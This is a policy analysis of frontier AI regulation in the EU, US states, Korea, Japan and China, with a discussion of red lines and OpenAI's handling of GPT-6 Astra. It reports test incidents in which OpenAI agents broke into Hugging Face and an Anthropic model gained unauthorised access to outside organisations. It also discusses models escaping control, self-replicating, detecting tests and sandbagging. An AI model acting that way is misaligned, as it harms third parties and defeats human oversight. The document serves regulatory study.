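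The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026), and some were Chinese (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Act therefore reaches developers that never signed the Code.

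Many of these companies were not asked about severe risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It is not public which set the Chinese companies received.

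The hardest case so far involves two signatories. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

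According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty would miss those cases because the developer doesn't have the information to report.

The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had fined neither company.

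The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

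The legal dispute over testing may matter even more. The AI Act exempts some research and development, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code (Samwald et al.) supports their view, since it says companies must manage risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

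If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have much the same gap as the Council of Europe treaty, and would not cover the situation in which these models broke into other organisations' systems. A minimum standard could avoid this dispute by stating that its duties apply while a company is still testing a model or using it only internally.

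## September 2025 to 2026: duties in American, Korean, Chinese and Japanese law

American state laws already cover some issues that the EU's rules may have missed. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to plan for risks from models that it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Illinois has a similar rule, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

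California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it was not specific enough and signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

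### Three laws from one template

The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which California defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute materially in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Providing information that is already public in a similar form does not count. A chatbot that defames someone or gives bad medical advice is therefore outside this part of the law, however many people use it.

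| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report on new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
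| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

California requires a company to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company that already publishes a system card can include all this there.

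Most leading developers therefore had little new to write. In its findings, the legislature described safety frameworks as an established voluntary practice but complained that not all companies report consistently. The law mainly adds consequences for false statements. A large developer may not mislead the public about how it follows its framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

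A developer may still black out passages in what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders have no way to check the stated reason, and the law does not require the developer to send the unredacted framework to the state, whereas signatories of the EU Code must send theirs to the AI Office.

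In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the section on fines covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones face no fine under that section, even if they skip the basic report and never tell the state about a serious incident.

New York gave its regulator more power. The Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which might eventually specify what a framework must contain, and large developers must help pay for the oversight. But the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

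### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first US state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on what the auditor may see, how long records must be kept and what the company must publish. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

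These compliance audits can show that a company ran the tests it promised and restricted access to its weights as it said it would. A company that promised little in its framework could pass every year, so the audits do not address ARI's complaint that no law requires safety practices to be adequate. They may still improve the frameworks indirectly, because an auditor can report that a promise is too vague to test.

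California also turned to outside checks in September 2026, with one law on independent verification (SB 813) and another on AI auditors (AB 1405).

Employees can see things that an annual audit misses. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

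Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except any that accuse them. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

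This whistleblower protection matters because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company skipped a test or guarded its weights poorly. Its main weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee. A product engineer who discovers a hidden test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar protections and confidential reporting channels in Illinois.

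### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and has not overridden the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb those laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly displace some state AI laws where they conflict.

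Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. A court could settle the question, but the state laws remain in force for now.

The administration has had more success in stopping new state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable". It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia intends to reintroduce it.

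The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The six sponsors are evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft from June that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

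The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaces the states' revenue test with one based on both revenue and AI spending. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Spending is a sensible test because a well-funded laboratory, which the state laws treat as small, can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

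However, the bill lets the official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested they might, the law would gradually cover fewer capable models unless Congress amended it.

Large developers would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, by an auditor with no financial stake in the company. The commerce department would set minimum contents for the frameworks, whereas the three states have so far left the contents mostly to companies. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which Illinois auditors do not assess. This comes much closer to a rule that safeguards must be adequate.

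The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. A developer can predict enormous benefits for almost any frontier model, from new medicines to economic growth, but nobody can measure the small probability of a disaster well enough to compare it with those benefits, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but the penalty would come only after something had gone wrong.

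The commerce secretary would also be able to issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The three state laws do not include this power.

### Would a federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would be close to a ceiling on state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which together are the core of the state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). States would keep their general laws and rules on matters such as the protection of minors.

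Trahan has since changed her mind about that clause, and on 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be preempted. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

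Her bill's prospects depend on the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their member Frank Pallone is in line to chair the House committee that has the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before early January, it lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a version that leaves stricter state laws in place, since his administration has spent a year trying to remove them.

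Countries would have a larger version of this argument about an international standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that the aim should be a harmonised national approach, because conflicting rules are especially costly for small companies. That concern matters less for frontier duties, which bind only a few rich companies and differ little between the three states. Fiefia objected that a three-year freeze on state law would leave states unable to respond to new risks, and called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

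One practical difficulty with a floor is that someone must decide which laws are stricter. A state law that requires audits but doesn't protect whistleblowers is stricter than the federal rule in one respect and weaker in another. Comparing laws duty by duty would be easier than ranking whole laws, and an international floor would need the same method.

### South Korea: the American threshold with small fines

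South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Unlike the American state laws, it is a general AI law that supports the industry, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and regulates "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. Article 32 is the part that resembles a frontier law.

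Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government set by decree. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American states, and the government added criteria about how advanced and how risky the system is. There is no revenue test. CSIS counted three models above the threshold, none of them Korean, so the article would for now mostly concern foreign companies. Those above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea for the government to deal with.

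Article 32 requires a covered company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also have a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article does not require it to publish a safety framework, protect its weights or hire an auditor.

The sanctions are mild. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry has also said it will impose no fines during a grace period of at least a year, which runs to January 2027 or later. For a company that spends billions on training, the order and the bad publicity matter far more than the fine.

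The act still matters for a minimum standard because it put a compute threshold and a duty to manage severe risks into binding law in a country outside Europe and the English-speaking world. American companies already use the same number for the threshold.

### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan chose a lighter law, meant mostly to encourage AI. The Diet passed the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and all of it was in force by September. The act set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan.

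Under Japan's act, companies that develop or use AI are supposed to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and give companies guidance and advice. The act has no compute threshold and no fines, and it does not impose any of the five candidate duties on frontier developers by name. It calls for guidelines that follow international norms, so Japan could apply the Hiroshima Code at home without passing another law.

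Official guidance that companies can legally ignore can still work when they value their relationship with the ministries, and Japanese companies often follow it. It is much less certain to influence a foreign developer with few staff in Japan. Other Japanese laws, on matters such as privacy and copyright, still apply to AI. If an international standard required penalties, Japan would have to change its law to meet it. A standard that let each country choose its own means would suit Japan better but would give other countries little assurance that anyone was enforcing it.

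### China: control of content

China regulated public chatbots before the other jurisdictions did, and for different reasons. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert the state, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism. It also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

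Under Article 17, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise society must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This covers most public chatbots. In practice, companies launch only after the authorities accept the registration, so China in effect has a pre-release approval step that California, New York and Illinois lack.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024. They list 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second set of questions checks that the model refuses what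 it should, and a third checks that it does not refuse too much.

This is content control, since it tests what a service tells the public. Severe-risk control covers what a model could help someone do or might do by itself. The two overlap a little, since a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions serves both. But a model that passes with perfect answers on politics could still help an expert team with a pathogen or break into a power company's network, because the test does not measure those abilities.

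Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratories therefore does not need the assessment, a gap that also exists in EU law. A company that serves only foreign customers is also exempt.

### China: severe risks, mostly in soft law

Chinese institutions discuss severe risks almost entirely in non-binding documents. In September 2025, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is official guidance for the whole field rather than a company's safety framework. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It proposes grading risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely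 it is deployed.

In December 2024, seventeen of the companies also signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. These commitments are much like the White House commitments of 2023, but they include nothing like the Seoul promise to publish thresholds and stop if a model exceeds them.

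The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, of which only Zhipu had signed at Seoul. Chinese developers that had not signed the summit text were thus willing to make some of the same promises at home. It is hard to tell how well they have kept these promises, since nobody has publicly scored them as Wang and colleagues scored the American companies.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a company's safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets two thresholds for test results. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and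 chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In a companion report, the two organisations tested a range of recent models and found none that crossed a red line.

The method is similar to those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which is good evidence that the idea of thresholds can spread between countries. It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies do, because the laboratory is not one of the three Chinese companies with models above 10^25 FLOP, and its framework does not bind any of them.

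Chinese law moved slightly in this direction on 1 January 2026, when amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect. They added an article on AI that directs the state to improve ethical rules, strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, and support the technology's development. The article does not give developers a specific duty, but it could serve as a basis for more detailed rules, which might cover the risks already listed in the governance framework.

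### Which duties recur outside Europe and the English-speaking countries

Risk assessment is the duty that recurs most clearly. Korea requires companies to assess severe risks, China requires them to assess content, and both require them to show the government their findings. A rule that developers must test their most capable models and submit the results would therefore not seem strange to Korean or Chinese officials. China would have to change what the tests cover, but its official guidance already names the relevant dangers.

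Of these laws, only California's requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and test summaries, which lets journalists, researchers and competitors compare them. Korea and China require companies to send such information to a ministry or regulator, and Japan's act doesn't require it at all. Published safety frameworks are therefore a less obvious starting point for international agreement than their popularity among American companies suggests. A minimum standard might have to let each country choose between requiring publication and requiring a full report to its own authorities, although foreigners would have to trust those authorities if it chose reports.

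None of these Asian laws specifically requires frontier developers to protect model weights. The countries' general cybersecurity rules may provide some of this protection, and no government has an obvious reason to oppose such a duty, so its absence probably reflects priorities more than disagreement. Among the laws compared here, only American ones include independent audits of safety frameworks and whistleblower protection written for frontier developers. Audits could spread if countries trusted each other's auditors. Whistleblower protection would be harder to extend to China, where an employee who reported a national AI company to outsiders could face risks that an AI standard would not remove.

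## September 2025 onwards: capability red lines or process duties

The duties on frontier developers in Europe, Korea and the American states are almost all process duties. Companies must test, report or publish, but none of these laws prohibits models from having a particular ability. A red line would forbid the release of a model with a prohibited ability, even if the company had met every process duty. Without one, a company in California could comply with all of SB 53 and still release a model that helps people make a biological weapon, if its own framework allowed the release.

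### The call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for such limits, began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had supported it, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

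The supporters include people from the United States and China. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security signed, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Employees sign as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Of the twelve developers that Epoch AI credits with the largest models, only Zhipu is listed as a supporting organisation, and it has apparently not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

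The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They don't specify the red lines, and the organisers give examples but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would ban uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, killing without human control or generating child sexual abuse material. Others would ban types of system, such as models that copy themselves without permission or that people can't immediately shut down. Leaving the list open probably attracted more signatures, but it means the signatures don't show agreement on any particular ban.

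The idea predates the campaign. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and called for several red lines, including one on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* argued that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The scientists also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

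The ministers who met in Seoul that May adopted a milder version. They agreed to identify thresholds that a frontier model must not cross without effective safeguards, so a model above the threshold is acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks mostly work the same way. Neither is strictly a red line, though the campaign's organisers cite both as early examples.

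The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a clear list. They wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them by the end of the year. Even this plan would only have started negotiations by the call's deadline for working enforcement.

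Governments still seemed far from an agreement in November. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted them to finish it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). American developers have a firmer deadline for a process duty. Under a nonbinding accord with the White House, they are supposed to have hired outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

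Governments also failed to commit to binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples. UN talks ended on 21 November with a decision to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), most countries supported work towards a treaty, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. This counts against the organisers' claim that red lines are the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The talks are weaker evidence about red lines such as a ban on self-replication, because armies want autonomous weapons, while no government has an obvious reason to want a model that copies itself without permission.

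The rule on nuclear weapons has been more successful. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. Guterres repeated the principle to the Security Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Both governments gave up little by agreeing to the rule, and it places no duty on companies that train models.

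### What a workable red line needs

A red line needs a defined limit, a reliable test, a body that decides whether someone has crossed it, and a consequence. How hard these are to provide depends on whether the rule limits a use, a behaviour or a capability.

| | Use: no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Behaviour: a model must never copy itself without permission | Capability: no model may be able to break into many well-protected systems unaided |
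|---|---|---|---|
| Defined limit | Fairly clear, though an officer could simply follow an AI's advice | Fairly clear, because copying is an identifiable action | Vague until someone defines "many" and "well-protected" |
| Reliable test | Inspection of command systems, which states keep secret | Attempts to provoke the model, which can't prove that it never will | Realistic hacking tasks, though a failure may only mean that the testers did poorly |
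| Body that decides | Each government, for its own forces | A regulator that weighs the developer's evidence | So far, the developer |
| Consequence | Diplomatic pressure, while the model stays legal | Redesign, or no release | Extra safeguards, a halt or a ban |

The campaign's organisers group the last two kinds together as limits on "behaviours", but the difference matters. A model that could explain how to make a biological weapon but always refuses to would satisfy a limit on behaviour while breaking a limit on capability. If its developer published the weights, users could train the refusals away, so a limit on behaviour offers little protection when a model's weights are open.

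A developer can sometimes enforce limits on use through its contracts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In early 2026 the company refused to give up the contract's restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But a contract binds only the customer who signs it, and another developer may accept the work.

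*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site that does not represent the organisation's views, suggests how to define a limit. Experts first describe one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then use further cases to narrow the grey area between them. This is fairly easy for self-replication and much harder for "power-seeking". The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves an AI system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That definition could cover an agent that installs a useful program to finish its assigned task.

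A precise definition can also delay the warning. In one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, a model speeds up AI research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and the pace lasts for several months. Outsiders could check that by comparing dates. But OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, since the company would confirm it only after months of rapid progress. The alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would give an earlier warning but is much harder to define.

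The biggest difficulty with limits on behaviour is proving that a system will comply. The post on the OECD's site compares AI developers to nuclear operators, who must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before they start a reactor. It says developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough, and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. An average error rate gives little assurance when attackers deliberately search for the errors.

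If a regulator demanded proof of this kind, it would probably have to keep most of today's chatbots off the market. The post accepts that developers might have to change how they build AI, because what society needs protection from doesn't depend on what companies can manage. Few governments would demand such proof. If they instead accepted good evidence that a violation is unlikely, officials would have to judge tests and safeguards, as they do under a process duty.

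Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model's test results differ significantly from its performance under real conditions, among the risks it is researching. It plans either to find tests that overcome the problem or to assume that the model is more capable than its score indicates. This affects safety frameworks too, but it is more serious for a red line if a single test determines whether a model is legal. A regulator could add a safety margin, but developers would then complain about losing models that were really below the limit.

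### A clear stop or a flexible duty

The best argument for red lines is that a company can't satisfy them by filing documents. A company can fulfil every process duty, with a careful framework, thorough tests and a clean audit, and still decide that a very dangerous model is acceptable. A red line takes that decision away from the company. It also applies to competitors, whose behaviour Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited as a reason for making their own promises more flexible.

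The organisers answer doubts about feasibility with examples from arms control. States negotiated the nuclear and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, despite deep distrust. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty shows that smaller countries can write binding rules without the largest military powers.

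These precedents are less helpful for frontier models. An inspector can count shells, but can learn what a model is able to do only by testing it. A shell full of nerve agent has no peaceful use, while the skill that lets a model attack a network also helps the network's owner find and repair the flaws. A coalition without the United States and China would leave out the home countries of most frontier developers, although it could set conditions for selling models in its own markets.

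Process duties avoid much of this because governments can adopt them without agreeing how much danger is too much. They can also change as people learn more. In April 2025, OpenAI split a broad category called "model autonomy" into three. It set thresholds for self-improvement, but moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research because it thought the ways a self-replicating model could cause harm were not yet well enough understood. Self-replication is one of the campaign's examples and is comparatively easy to define, but if OpenAI is right, it is harder to say at what point it becomes dangerous. A treaty written too early could then draw the line in the wrong place.

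The same flexibility lets companies weaken rules that become inconvenient, as several have done with their safety frameworks. An outside authority could limit this if changes required its approval. Without one, companies may cite "new evidence" when the only change is that a competitor has released something better.

I think outright bans suit uses with no legitimate purpose, such as generating child sexual abuse material, but most dangerous capabilities need a conditional threshold. If no known safeguard could contain a capability, governments would need an unconditional stop instead, and they would have to agree on it before any company had a finished model to sell.

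### When GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra illustrates how a threshold works in practice. Under the company's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The campaign's organisers quote this rule as a sign that companies have already begun to implement red lines.

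In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's hacking abilities before release. Later that month it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

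On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model that month, initially with restricted access, in line with an earlier article in The New Indian Express, *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident*.

Crossing the threshold therefore changed how OpenAI protected the model, who could use it and probably when it came out, but did not prevent its release. OpenAI's rule never required a permanent stop. But the rule gives the company wide discretion, since OpenAI writes the standards and decides whether it has met them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

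A strict international ban on this capability would have kept Astra off the market. OpenAI might have broken the ban without knowing, because it confirmed the capability only after it had built the model. A ban on developing such models would therefore need a warning level below the prohibited one, regular tests during training, and rules for handling a model found to have the capability, since its weights would still be worth stealing.

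The campaign's own example on hacking is milder. It would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including by finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. That ban might have covered Astra, depending on whether OpenAI's restrictions amount to control. Someone would have to judge the safeguards, as under a process duty, but an international rule could give that job to someone outside OpenAI.

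### Thresholds that lead to a meeting or a pause

Under some proposals, crossing a shared threshold would trigger a consequence short of a ban. In the Call for Control of September 2026, 22 political leaders suggested a possible UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the leaders did not define those thresholds.

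This would spare governments from agreeing on the response in advance. But they would still need to know that a model had crossed the threshold, and the developer, which usually finds out first, would have to tell them early. Only about three weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its confirmation, so a meeting called after the confirmation would have left governments little time to affect the release. The governments could also meet without deciding anything.

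OpenAI has proposed a different combination. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

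They suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester records the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that came next, then takes the geometric mean, a kind of average, of those probabilities. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, so a model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better predictions produce a lower score.

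The measure has some appeal for a shared standard because it produces one number from the model's predictions rather than from how it acts in a staged test, which probably makes deliberate underperformance harder. But the scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text, divides it the same way and has not trained its models on it.

Perplexity also measures general skill rather than danger. Further training and better tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking concerns a model equipped with tools. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a model as dangerous as Astra. The other tests would have to catch this, which brings back the problems of definition and test recognition.

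OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki had called in a 22 November essay for shared measures of AI progress and monitoring, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

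The proposal is still far from a workable rule. It includes a candidate test but no threshold figures, no body to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway. Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It suggested limiting the yearly growth in AI capability and creating an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release.

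OpenAI has a commercial interest in shared limits. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. That interest is a reason to examine the details closely, particularly the choice of measure, but not to dismiss the idea, because any careful developer faces the same problem when its competitors don't stop.

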